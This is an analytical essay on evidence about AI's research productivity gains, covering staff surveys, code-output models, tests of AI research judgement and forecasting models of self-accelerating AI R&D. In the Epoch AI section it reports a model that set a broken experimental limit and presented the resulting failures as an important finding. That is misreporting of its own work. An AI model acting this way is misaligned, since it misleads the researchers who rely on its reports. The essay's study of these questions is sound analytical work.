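The 349 people who answered METR's survey in early 2026 included 129 academics and doctoral students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. At the median, they estimated that AI made them three times as fast and their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR asked about value in three ways, partly to see whether people's answers agreed. It asked how many months they would have needed without AI to produce work as valuable as the previous month's, how many copies of themselves without AI their team would have to hire to replace them, and what fraction of the value they could have produced without AI.

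Someone who says their work would have taken two months without AI should also say they could have produced about half the value in one month without it. Answers to those two questions differed noticeably, which suggests that people find it hard to quantify their own gain. Respondents were more consistent about the direction of the gain over time. The median respondent recalled a 1.3-fold gain for March 2025, reported a twofold gain a year later and expected a 2.5-fold gain by March 2027.

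Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, although the rate was much higher among its own staff and their contacts. When the response rate is this low, a difference of a few percentage points between groups can greatly change the result. Suppose half of the people emailed had raised their output by 20% and half had doubled it. If 1% of the first group and 3% of the second replied, the overall response rate would be 2%, and three quarters of respondents would report a doubling.

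People who used AI more, had used it for longer or worked at start-ups reported larger gains in value, as did users of coding agents such as Claude Code. Practice may increase the gains, or people who benefit from AI may use it more. METR also asked how long respondents had been programming (12 years on average), but it reports gains by AI use and not by ability.

METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. They knew about the earlier trial in which developers misjudged AI's effect, and may have lowered their answers to allow for it. METR tentatively thinks this made their answers more accurate, but the staff may have overcorrected, or may do work that AI helps with less.

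If AI were making a few people exceptionally productive, they should be among the respondents who reported the largest gains. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions, and METR looked at each case. It could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. It was somewhat suspicious of two more and had too little information about another two. The seventh seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, but METR thought this was better described as a gain in speed or quantity than in value.

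The respondents do seem to value the tools, since the median respondent would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep them for that month. METR considers this weak evidence because it had to estimate salaries with an AI model and because employers receive much of the benefit of their staff's extra output.

### Anthropic's polls

Anthropic has asked its staff similar questions several times. Some results are percentage gains and others are multiples. A 100% gain in the table is the same as a twofold gain.

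| Poll | Respondents | Reported gain in productivity or output |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 132 engineers and researchers | 50% on average |
| Claude Opus 4.6, published February 2026 | 16 staff | 30% to 700%, with a median of 100% and a mean of 152% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, March 2026 | 130 research staff | Median of about fourfold, or 300% |

The first poll is the best documented. Anthropic (2025) recruited 68 of the respondents through posts on internal message channels and the other 64 by writing to 207 people directly. The respondents weren't anonymous, and they were rating their employer's product. On average, they said they used Claude in 59% of their work and that 27% of that work wouldn't have happened without it, which comes to about 16% of all their work.

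Respondents' gains varied a lot. Reported productivity rose strongly with use of Claude, and 14% of respondents said they had more than doubled their output. Some people spent more time on tasks when they used Claude, often because they had to repair its code. The average reported gain of 50% is fairly close to the 67% rise in merged pull requests per engineer per day that internal data showed when the engineering staff adopted Claude Code. However, the number of pull requests doesn't measure the value of the work.

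The poll in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 was too small for its mean to be reliable. Leaving out the person who reported a 700% gain would reduce the mean from 152% to about 115%.

In a risk report that month, Anthropic also cited a small staff survey in arguing that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and found that the survey provided little evidence, because it had few respondents, coarse answer options and poor framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but only because of other evidence.

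Anthropic then polled 130 people about Mythos Preview, a model it gave only to selected partners. Respondents were supposed to compare their output with what they would have produced without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on regardless. The model's *System Card* (2026) reports that answers varied widely, with a geometric mean of about fourfold. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower, since many respondents may not have thought carefully about the definition.

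In the first weeks after Anthropic staff got Mythos Preview, several reported that it had independently made a major research contribution. When Anthropic followed up, it found that each contribution was real but smaller than staff had thought, or different in kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

### Greenblatt's objection to the fourfold figure

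Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objected in April 2026 that nobody outside Anthropic could tell what the fourfold figure meant. In Redwood's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he distinguishes several things people might mean by such a number.

Serial labour acceleration is the most demanding of these measures. A company's serial labour acceleration from AI is X if it would be equally well off giving up AI and having all its staff do everything X times as fast, including meetings, thinking and writing. Parallel labour acceleration is defined the same way, but with X times as many staff instead of faster staff. A fourfold parallel gain is worth much less than a fourfold serial gain, because a larger staff has to coordinate and because one person often has to wait for another to finish the previous step.

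Current work acceleration is the time last week's work would have taken without AI, divided by the time it actually took. METR gives the example of an academic who spends a tenth of the week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. If AI didn't speed up the other 36 hours of a 40-hour week, the whole week's work would have taken 156 hours without AI, or 3.9 times as long, even though the academic gained only a website.

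Much the same happens at Anthropic. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that greatly reduced one kind of software error, and the engineer in charge estimated that the same work would have taken a person four years. All four years would count towards current work acceleration, although Anthropic says the fixes wouldn't have been made without AI.

Greenblatt guessed that Anthropic's serial labour acceleration was about 1.55, or about 1.75 for research engineering alone, and that well-informed Anthropic employees would also put it closer to 1.5 than to 4. Greenblatt calculated that a true fourfold acceleration would make AI progress about 1.75 times as fast. It would also mean that AI was much closer to automating research than Greenblatt had believed, and would move Greenblatt's median forecast for AI that automates coding from about four years away to about 1.3 years.

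Anthropic and Greenblatt agree that AI hadn't doubled the overall pace of progress. Anthropic combined the poll with its own estimate of how much progress depends on researchers' output, and got a multiplier below two. The two disagree about how far beyond fourfold the gain would have to go to double the pace. Greenblatt thinks serial labour acceleration would have to rise by only another third, to about 5.3. Anthropic estimated that uplift would have to be about fortyfold, roughly ten times what staff reported.

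The two estimates differ enormously, though they seem to measure the same quantity. Greenblatt suggests two explanations. Anthropic may be using a model of AI progress very unlike the public ones, in which case it should publish the model or let outsiders review it. Or respondents may have reported a general impression of usefulness that doesn't correspond to any exact kind of uplift. The second explanation seems more likely, since Anthropic itself has expressed doubts about the answers. METR later said it also suspected that staff had overestimated their gains from Mythos Preview, in comments printed in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published in September.

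### What eight times as much code implies

Code records don't depend on anyone's impression of their own productivity. Kwa's estimate of about 2.5 starts from the eightfold rise in merged code per contributor at Anthropic by the second quarter of 2026. Suppose that the value of a researcher's work depends on the amount of code they produce and the amount of everything else, such as thinking, writing and discussion:

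value = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

where β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa asked colleagues for reasonable values of β, and the median was about 0.5. If AI speeds up only coding, the amount of other work stays the same, so eight times as much code multiplies value by 8^0.5, or 2.83. Eight is three doublings, and each doubling of code alone raises value by a factor of only 1.41.

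This formula fixes the elasticity of substitution between code and other work at 1. Kwa also tried other values, but the result hardly changed.

| Elasticity of substitution | Implied speed-up in coding | Implied share of time now spent coding | Gain in value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (poor substitutes) | 23-fold | 17% | 2.75-fold |
| 1 (the formula above) | 8-fold | 50% | 2.83-fold |
| 2 (good substitutes) | 4.8-fold | 83% | 2.91-fold |

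If extra code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers will move their time away from coding once AI makes it fast. Producing eight times as much code would then require AI to make each hour of coding 23 times as productive, and researchers would have many more hours for everything else. If code is a good substitute, they will spend most of their time on it, and a much smaller speed-up would produce the same amount of code. The two effects nearly cancel, but Kwa shows that this is partly a coincidence, because they cancel best when code output rises about 7.4-fold.

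The result is much more sensitive to β. The same formula would give a gain of 1.9 if researchers had spent 30% of their time coding, and 4.3 if they had spent 70%. Kwa recognises that a fuller analysis should vary this share.

Kwa also allowed for AI helping less with the code that matters most. In one example, researchers split their coding time equally between low-stakes and high-stakes code before they had AI, which then speeds up low-stakes coding 23-fold and high-stakes coding 2.8-fold. The gain in value falls to 2.49 in this case, and ranges from 2.33 to 2.66 across the splits that Kwa finds plausible.

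The new code may also be wordier. In METR's first trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. Adjusting for this with Kwa's central estimate, 1.83, would reduce the eightfold rise to 4.4-fold and the gain in value to about twofold. But wordiness can't easily explain the recent growth. Output per person was 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025, when AI already wrote most of the code, and reached 5.8 times in the next quarter and eight times in the one after. Kwa's impression is that the newer models aren't much wordier than those they replaced.

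Some of the code may also be for what METR's staff call Cadillac tasks. For example, Kwa's colleagues have used AI to diagram the dependencies between a project's tasks, and to redo a project's entire statistical method for a single check. Such code is presumably worth something, or people wouldn't spend time on it. If AI makes it 25 times as fast to write, and a researcher still prefers an hour of it to an hour of writing core code by hand, each line should be worth at least a twenty-fifth as much as a line of core code. This assumes that people use their time sensibly, but they may write more code because AI has made it fun.

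Kwa's 2.5 is well above Greenblatt's 1.55, but plausible adjustments can account for the difference. If 45% of the lines were padding and 45% of the remainder added nothing, the eightfold rise would shrink to 2.4-fold and the formula would give 1.55. To get a fourfold gain from eight times as much code, AI would also have to double the speed of researchers' other work. The poll could be right only if AI was already helping a lot with thinking, writing and discussion, or if researchers used to spend well over half their time on code.

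### Who gains inside a laboratory

The fourfold average doesn't show which of Anthropic's researchers gained most. In a laboratory of ten researchers, five might produce 9 units each and the other five 1 unit each. If half report a twofold gain from AI and half an eightfold gain, the geometric mean is four. The laboratory's total rises from 50 units to 130 (2.6-fold) if the less productive five have the eightfold gains, and to 370 (7.4-fold) if the more productive five do.

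Average code output has the same problem. If all contributors started with equal output, an eightfold rise could mean that everyone merges eight times as much code, or that 90% merge four times as much and 10% merge 44 times as much. Kwa notes that the average covers everyone who has contributed code in the past twelve months, so it could also change if different kinds of staff began or stopped coding.

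Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5, published in June, reports that most of the acceleration is in carrying out engineering work, not in research judgement. Under Kwa's formula, people who used to spend most of their time coding should then gain most. If everyone's code output rises eightfold, the value of an engineer's work rises 5.3-fold for someone who used to code for 80% of the week, but only 1.5-fold for a research lead who coded for 20% of it. Junior staff probably do more of the coding, so this would narrow the gap between them and their seniors. But this calculation counts only the research lead's own code, and someone who chooses experiments for a team of ten may benefit more from the team's faster work than from their own.

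Anthropic's 2025 interviews contain evidence for both views. A senior engineer thought AI tools were making junior engineers more productive and bolder in their choice of projects. A security engineer said Claude had proposed a clever but dangerous solution, the kind a very talented junior colleague might propose, and that only someone with experience would have recognised the problem.

Experienced people's time is also becoming scarcer. Anthropic says that reviewing code has become a bottleneck, and that its staff now have far more ideas and projects than it can pursue. In a separate survey about Mythos Preview, 18 staff named weaknesses including long, ambiguous tasks, understanding the organisation's priorities, checking its own work, and taste. Only one of them thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. If AI produces plenty of code and drafts but can't be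 trusted to choose between them, people who choose well become more valuable even if AI doesn't make them any faster. Survey questions about personal speed or output wouldn't measure that increase in value.

Anthropic's later statements are about the company's overall pace. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that the company said in August that AI was making its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. In September it still saw no sustained doubling due to AI, though it warned that its lagging indicators might miss very recent acceleration. In October, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, but this estimate covers every cause of faster progress, so it doesn't show whether AI has doubled the company's pace.

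Much of the evidence behind these statements is not public. In June Anthropic withheld many of its internal measures for competitive reasons, and in August it redacted many of its leading indicators of acceleration. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists material Anthropic shared privately with METR, including the survey questions behind the February risk report, details of the follow-up with participants and some results of monitoring for acceleration. Outsiders also can't run trials of the strongest models while those models stay internal. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic had no plans to release a model that appeared to be more powerful than Mythos.

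Anthropic could publish a good deal about who gains most from AI assistance without revealing how its models work. It already tracks merged code by contributor, so it could group engineers by how much they merged in 2024 and report how much each group's output has grown since. It would also have to compare the groups over an earlier period, because regression to the mean would make the least active engineers appear to gain most. Lines of code would still be a poor measure of research judgement. METR advises surveying managers, which is more promising for this purpose because a manager who knew a team before it had coding agents can judge whose work has improved most.

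## Tests of AI's own research judgement against human experts

So far, AI has mostly helped people carry out research they chose themselves. If it also helps them choose, who gains will depend on how its judgement compares with theirs. Suppose three researchers each run ten experiments a year and get 1, 2 and 4 useful results respectively. An AI whose choices succeed two times in ten would double the weakest researcher's results and do nothing for the other two. An AI that succeeds five times in ten would bring all three up to 5, so differences in their own judgement would no longer affect their results.

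Tests in 2026 comparing AI's research judgement with that of human experts produced very different findings. In one, the best model was only slightly better than chance at picking the research proposals that experts preferred. In another, the best model got the same results as the best expert attempt with less than half as much computing.

### Choosing between proposals

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can tell strong AI safety proposals from weak ones. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 short proposals, three for each of 45 questions, and recruited ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience. Four researchers scored each set of three from 1 to 5, discussed their scores in pairs and then revised them.

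Before the discussions, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time. Some had misread a proposal, while others expected different things from a technique or cared more about novelty than about importance. To get a usable answer key, Baig and colleagues kept only preferences from researchers who were strongly confident after the discussion and whose scores for the two proposals differed by at least two points. They also limited how often any proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs. They estimate that other researchers would agree with the key on these pairs 77% of the time. The models scored between 41% and 60%, and Claude Fable 5 scored highest.

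Agreement isn't the same as being right. Nobody carried out the proposals, and one researcher supplied about 40% of the key. A model with better judgement than that researcher would lose marks wherever the two differed. As a rough guide to how much this matters, suppose every pair has a right answer and each researcher finds it with probability q, independently of the others. Two researchers then agree with probability

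q² + (1 − q)² = 0.77

which gives q = 0.87. Even a perfect judge would therefore score only about 87%, and Fable 5's 60% would mean that it was right about 64% of the time. If safety researchers share blind spots, a perfect judge would score lower still.

Fable 5's lead over chance may also be luck. If all 19 models had guessed at random, the best of them would have reached 60% roughly half the time. However, Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% as Baig and colleagues let it reason for longer, which suggests some skill.

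The model scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Together with its overall score, that implies it chose the experts' favourite in only about a quarter of the 18 pairs that answered the same question. A researcher with one problem and several possible projects needs this second kind of comparison. Models tended to favour whichever proposal answered the question more directly, despite instructions to judge the idea itself.

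Some other tests that Baig and colleagues cite use citations to score the answers. In one, models from late 2025 read summaries of 38 papers on training language models by reinforcement learning and predicted which would gather citations fastest. All the models did about equally poorly. No people took the test, so it doesn't show how the models compare with researchers. Citations also depend on fame and fashion as well as on the quality of an idea.

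### Choosing the next step

Anthropic also tested Claude's judgement on smaller research decisions about what to try next. It used its own researchers' sessions with Claude from January to March 2026, on open-ended problems such as finding out why a training run kept crashing, and picked 129 moments at which the researcher had taken a detour before getting back on track. Several Claude models were given the session up to that point and proposed a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's proposal or the researcher's choice was better. Proposals from Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, were judged better 51% of the time, compared with 64% for Mythos Preview in April 2026.

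The selection favours the models, because a move that led to a detour is easier to beat than an ordinary one. Anthropic says this isn't a like-for-like comparison. It also tried 127 moments at which the researcher's move had been strong, and there the models won only about 20% of the time. If a share d of all moments were detours and the rest were strong moves, Claude would win with probability

0.64d + 0.20(1 − d)

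This is more than half only if d is above 68%, which would be a lot of detours for a competent researcher. Real sessions also contain many moments between these two extremes, and Anthropic gives no result for those.

A second researcher might also have beaten the first at 64% of the detours. Without testing that, we can't tell whether Claude's judgement is better or worse than Anthropic's staff's. The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative because both models were tested on the same moments, although a Claude judge may somewhat prefer how newer Claude models write.

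Claude's suggestions could still help a researcher with better judgement than Claude, if that researcher can recognise when Claude's suggestion is better than their own idea. A researcher who always follows the suggestions could end up worse off, as with the business advice in Kenya.

### Proposing and running experiments

*IdeaTaste* (2026) tested whether models can produce research ideas, which is harder than choosing them from a list. Six models used the literature available in 2025 to write more than 90,000 proposals, which were compared with what four research fields published in 2026. The models took up the same problems and methods as those fields but rarely arrived at the same concrete approaches. Experts who didn't know which proposals came from AI marked the AI proposals down most on their chance of success. The AI proposals that matched no human paper did worst of all, which suggests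 they weren't good ideas that researchers had missed.

In *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), six models read seven recent papers on language processing, proposed small follow-up experiments in sets of five, and ranked each set. An AI agent attempted every proposed experiment, and AI judges rated 194 of the 415 sound, valuable and new. The models' top-ranked experiments matched the judges' favourites more often than random picks would have, but Kanke couldn't show that they did better than taking the experiment each model had written first.

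The models also had many of the same ideas. For one paper, all four larger models started with the same check, whether they worked alone or as a team. If every laboratory asks similar models what to do next, the suggestions may help weaker laboratories catch up without giving any laboratory a lead.

AI did best in Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, which separates judgement from coding. The model being tested only describes experiments and interprets their results, while another AI does the programming. There were eight tasks, on subjects such as choosing training data, each with up to 40 hours of computing on a single chip. Twenty-four experts, including people who had recently worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, attempted the same tasks with the same AI programmer. Jaffe and Sherburn took the best human attempt at each task and calculated

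compute multiplier = expert's computing time / model's computing time

for reaching the same score. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost an average of $282, compared with $9,123 for the experts'.

Scoring typically took less than ten minutes, which is rare in research. On four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn also tried hiding the scores and the scoring method. The multiplier for Opus 5.0, an earlier model, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance. The comparison also puts the model at a disadvantage, because the experts could see their scores.

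The strongest experts were also better at recognising noise. They began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check. Jaffe and Sherburn found no truly new component in any of the models' 540 submissions or in any of the experts' submissions.

### What a human idea adds

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether AI does better with an expert's guidance. Its agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8, tried to train deception and nine other faults out of a model, using public benchmarks to measure progress. Twenty-eight experienced researchers had up to eight hours to devise methods for the same benchmarks. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score and the researchers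 20%.

That comparison is lopsided because the agents could test and revise their methods, while the researchers had to get theirs right on the first attempt. In a fairer comparison, agents that started from the researchers' ideas did no better than agents that started from their own. The source of the first idea may not matter much when a benchmark can quickly expose a bad one.

Quick feedback seems to help less when a task requires a new idea. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test in which agents tried to discover a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of that technique's gains, even though the experiments used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The test covered only one technique, and most human researchers would also fail to match a published success in a given project.

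### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI has also given models some of its staff's regular tasks, such as planning research projects. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the two best models in October met 65% of the criteria Epoch applies to human work. The models proposed promising research directions but struggled to turn them into runnable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on the length of other models' output that 22% of runs never reached an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models.

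Newer models still fell short in November, when Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models tested met Epoch's own standard for employees on any task. On the research tasks, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. Some of the lost marks may reflect Epoch's preferences, but mistaking a faulty setup for a discovery would be a serious error under any standard.

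The models also chose their own output over better work by people. A junior researcher who asks a model to choose between its plan and a colleague's better one could therefore easily end up with the worse plan.

### Mathematics, where checking is fast

In mathematics, AI has recently solved problems that the best human experts had failed to solve for generations. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. In an account quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge describes trying to combine two ideas that had worked in a simpler setting, and guiding Claude to a similar situation in the real problem. After that, Alpöge writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."

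OpenAI's model needed much less guidance for the results the company released in October. According to Mowshowitz's earlier post *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. The model solved or made progress on 372 of them (about 9%), and the user's mathematical ability hardly mattered on those problems.

Alpöge's timeline for the proof starts with a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October and ends on 16 November. OpenAI's model had found a useful piece, and Alpöge recognised what it could lead to. That suggests an expert can still add a great deal on the hardest problems, but we don't know how much, because nobody gave Claude the same problem with an average mathematician in charge. The value of an expert user might be easier to see on the 91% of problems where OpenAI's model made no reported progress.

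Fast computer checking also reduces the need for expertise in verifying proofs. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Alpöge released the proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that he finished four machine checks the day after the release and found no errors.

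Suppose an AI finds a correct proof on 2% of its attempts. In 200 attempts, it has a 98% chance of finding at least one, and a proof checker will identify it as reliably for a beginner as for a professor. Without a checker, a beginner who picks one of the 200 at random has only a 2% chance of being right. A checker therefore removes much of the advantage that experts get from spotting AI's mistakes.

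Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians think it means, and to explain the proof. Rubinstein confirmed the statement's meaning and, with help from several AI models, began explaining the proof. The second draft of the explanation was 265 pages long and still relied on thirteen statements that it didn't prove.

### AI's place among human researchers

The same model can rank very differently depending on the kind of judgement being tested. Opus 5 scored near chance on TASTE, but when it could see its scores, it roughly matched the best expert attempts on the four TasteVal tasks. It seems to do well on those tasks by learning quickly from results, which doesn't help it choose between untried proposals.

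We can use the TasteVal results to estimate roughly where Opus 5.5 would rank among human experts. With 24 experts and eight tasks, the best human attempt was typically the best of three, or about 0.85 standard deviations above the median. The AI Futures Project's formula for research judgement multiplies value by about 1.55 for each standard deviation, so the best attempt would be about 1.45 times as good as the median one. Opus 5.5 would then be 2.3 × 1.45, or 3.3, times as good as the median expert, about the level of the best person in 340. At the lower end of its interval, it would be at only the 88th percentile. The formula is partly guesswork, and TasteVal's experts may not be typical of the people it describes.

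TASTE would put the best model it covers below a typical safety researcher with a few years' experience. The models it covers date from August or earlier, so newer ones may do better, but Epoch AI's November results suggest that models were still weak at open-ended judgement.

A laboratory could therefore already hand AI many decisions in work that a computer can score within minutes, and differences in its researchers' judgement would matter less there. AI's advice on research directions whose value may take months to become clear would mainly help researchers who choose poorly themselves, provided they can tell when to take it. The best researchers would keep most of their advantage in choosing directions, and cheaper experiments would give them more chances to use it.

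## What the spread of ability does in models of accelerating AI research

To predict how much AI will speed up its own development, forecasters have to estimate how much a whole laboratory gains from using it. That gain depends on how much the researchers differ in productivity and which of them AI helps. The main models greatly simplify both factors, which matters more for some of their conclusions than for others.

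### From individual gains to a laboratory's total

Suppose output in a laboratory is lognormal with σ = 1, so the top 10% of researchers produce 39% of it. AI triples the output of the top 10% and raises everyone else's 1.2-fold. The laboratory's output then grows by a factor of

0.39 × 3 + 0.61 × 1.2 = 1.9

but the median researcher reports a gain of only 1.2. If the top 10% gain 1.2-fold and everyone else gains threefold, the laboratory's output grows by a factor of 2.3 and the median researcher reports 3. The median answer is far too low in one case and too high in the other.

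Helping the lower 90% adds more in this example because they still produce most of the output. The two patterns would add the same amount if the top 10% produced half of the output, which in a lognormal distribution requires a σ of about 1.3. At σ = 2, the top 10% produce 76%. Tripling their output then makes the laboratory 2.6 times as productive, while tripling everyone else's makes it 1.6 times as productive.

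Surveys often report medians, as METR's did, and the error can carry over into forecasts. In mid-2026 the AI Futures Project began using coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers, to predict when AI will automate coding. The simplest version of the model assumes that uplift minus one doubles at regular intervals. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, put uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months, and the uplift at full automation at 20. Uplift minus one would have to grow from 1 to 19, which would take about 21 months.

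In the imaginary laboratory where AI mainly helps the top 10%, the same method gives a forecast of 33 months when it starts from the median answer of 1.2, and 22 months when it starts from the true total of 1.9. In the laboratory where AI mainly helps everyone else, it gives 16 months from the median and 19 from the true total. So using the median could make the forecast 11 months too late or three months too early.

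### How the AI Futures Model treats judgement

The AI Futures Model, which the project published in December 2025, is unusual in treating research judgement separately from coding. Its central equation is

research effort = judgement × experiment throughput

where throughput is the rate at which a laboratory can carry out experiments, given its coding labour and experiment compute. Research effort improves software efficiency S, the capability a laboratory gets from a given amount of computing power:

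growth rate of S = research effort × S^(−β)

Here β sets how quickly further improvements become harder to find. AI first raises throughput by automating coding. As compute for experiments becomes scarce, faster coding helps less, and further acceleration has to come mainly from better judgement.

The model uses the lognormal spread of human judgement described earlier, in which the best researcher in a thousand has 3.7 times the judgement of the median. That researcher is 3.1 standard deviations above the median, slightly more than the 3 used before, so σ is 0.42. This spread is mild, with the top 10% accounting for about 20% of total judgement.

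According to the AI Futures Project, Eli Lifland, another of the forecasters, has since raised his estimate of the ratio from 3.7 to 4 after early results from a test of research judgement by P-Zero Research. Kokotajlo already used 4, and their colleague Brendan Halstead uses 4.35. Even at 4.35, σ is only 0.48 and the top 10% account for 21%.

In the model, AI replaces every researcher whose judgement is worse than its own, and the laboratory's overall judgement is the mean. Suppose AI then chooses the replaced researchers' experiments as well as it can. With the original spread, AI at the 10th percentile raises the mean by about 1%, AI at the median by 12%, and AI at the 90th percentile by 61%. AI that matches the best researcher in a thousand makes the mean 3.4 times as high.

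AI with median judgement therefore adds surprisingly little. It improves only the work of the bottom half of researchers, who contributed about a third of the total, and some of them were already nearly as good as the AI. Most of the gain comes as AI overtakes the best researchers.

### Leaders who choose for everyone

Kwa has objected that a mean probably understates what the best researchers contribute, because they set directions for everyone else. If 0.3% of the staff have 3.7 times the median judgement, they supply only about 1% of the laboratory's total judgement in the model, which seems much too low.

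The model's developers replied that they had meant to replace the mean but ran out of time. A more faithful version would have to track how much experiment compute each person and each AI gets, which would make the model much more complicated. They also noted that the model leaves out the possibility that human and AI judgement complement each other.

AI is likely to improve the choice of experiments less in a laboratory where the best researchers already make that choice. Suppose the top 10% of researchers choose all of a laboratory's experiments. With σ = 0.42, the average experiment is then worth almost twice as much as when everyone chooses their own. AI with median judgement adds nothing, because the researchers choosing experiments already have better judgement. AI that matches the best researcher in a thousand raises the value of the average experiment by a factor of 1.7, compared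 with 3.4 if everyone had been choosing their own.

There is some evidence that laboratories do work more like this. In a survey for *AI 2027*, laboratory researchers estimated that replacing an actual laboratory's staff with top researchers would make it 2.5 times as productive, and that replacing a staff of median researchers with top ones would make it 6.25 times as productive. This implies that an actual laboratory is 2.5 times as productive as one staffed only by median researchers. In the AI Futures Model's distribution, the mean is 9% above the median, but if the top 10% choose everything, the average experiment is worth 2.1 times what the median researcher would get from it, which is closer to the survey's ratio. The survey answers are guesses about imaginary laboratories, so I wouldn't put much weight on the exact figures, but they favour Kwa's side of the argument.

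### When better judgement speeds up its own improvement

If AI's judgement improves the software that the next AI runs on, progress could in principle accelerate without any more coding labour or computing power. The AI Futures Project calls this a taste-only singularity. To see when it happens, hold throughput constant and suppose that AI's judgement is proportional to S^m, so that m is the number of doublings in judgement for each doubling of software efficiency. Then

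growth rate of S ∝ S^(m − β)

and progress speeds up if m is greater than β. In words, better software has to improve judgement faster than it uses up the easy discoveries. Each doubling of judgement takes 2^(β/m − 1) times as long as the one before.

In the median case of the December 2025 version, m was 0.248 and β was 0.315, so each doubling took about 20% longer than the last. Making software ten times as efficient made judgement 1.8 times as good, but judgement had to become 2.1 times as good to keep up. The condition held in 38% of the simulations.

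The spread of human ability affects this result because the model measures AI's progress in human standard deviations. If better software moves AI up by a fixed number of standard deviations, m is higher when each one represents a larger difference in ability. With everything else unchanged, the median case would show acceleration if the best researcher in a thousand had about 5.3 times the median researcher's judgement instead of 3.7 times.

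The 2026 revisions move the model towards that point. Lifland raised the ratio to 4 and the rate at which AI climbs the human range from 2.1 to 2.3. Scaling m to match gives about 0.29, still short of 0.315. Halstead's values (a ratio of 4.35 and a rate of 2.69) give about 0.36 and Kokotajlo's (4 and 3) about 0.38, which would both satisfy the condition. This calculation is rough and leaves β at its 2025 value, but it shows that the median case is close to the boundary. Modest disagreements about how much better the top researchers are, or how fast AI is catching up with them, can therefore change whether the model predicts acceleration.

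A wider human spread doesn't necessarily raise m. Lifland and colleagues estimated AI's rate of improvement from how fast it had moved through the human range on other tasks. If people differ more in research judgement than in those tasks, AI may take longer to cross each standard deviation. The two effects could cancel, and AI would then reach the top of the human range later but improve no faster from there.

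Extrapolating beyond the human range is harder still. By the model's rule of thumb, someone nine standard deviations above the median would have about 50 times the median's judgement (3.7^(9/3)). Kwa doubts that anyone knows whether ideas 50 times as good exist. The developers point out that the model includes an upper limit, which slows the growth of judgement at very high levels. Their 12-person survey gives some support for the exponential within the human range, but it can't test it above that range.

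A laboratory can make very fast progress without a taste-only singularity, because its computing power also keeps growing. In the median simulation, AI took about five years to go from automating coding to far surpassing the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the mid-2026 version of the model, AI needs a new training run before it can benefit from better software, which makes the fastest scenarios less likely.

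### Counting a better researcher as several ordinary ones

The forecaster Tom Davidson instead converts differences in ability into extra researchers. In one illustration, a researcher one standard deviation better is worth three working in parallel, and tripling the number of researchers makes progress 1.5 times as fast. Each further standard deviation has the same effect, so researchers three standard deviations better are equivalent to 27 times as many people and make progress 1.5³, or about 3.4, times as fast.

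Davidson's conversion makes two unrealistic assumptions, that quality is interchangeable with numbers and that adding people never stops helping. Davidson doesn't believe that a large enough crowd of average researchers could do whatever a genius does, but hopes that the errors from the two assumptions roughly cancel out. If each additional standard deviation of ability speeds up progress by the same factor, the conversion gives the right answer despite these assumptions.

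That condition could fail above the human range. One critic argued that an AI more intelligent than anyone before it might find many ideas that are easy for it but remain undiscovered because they were nearly impossible for everyone else. Davidson found the argument interesting and suggested a way to test it with people. If being the very best gives a special advantage, the gap in results between the tenth-best researcher and the best should be larger than expected from their difference in ability.

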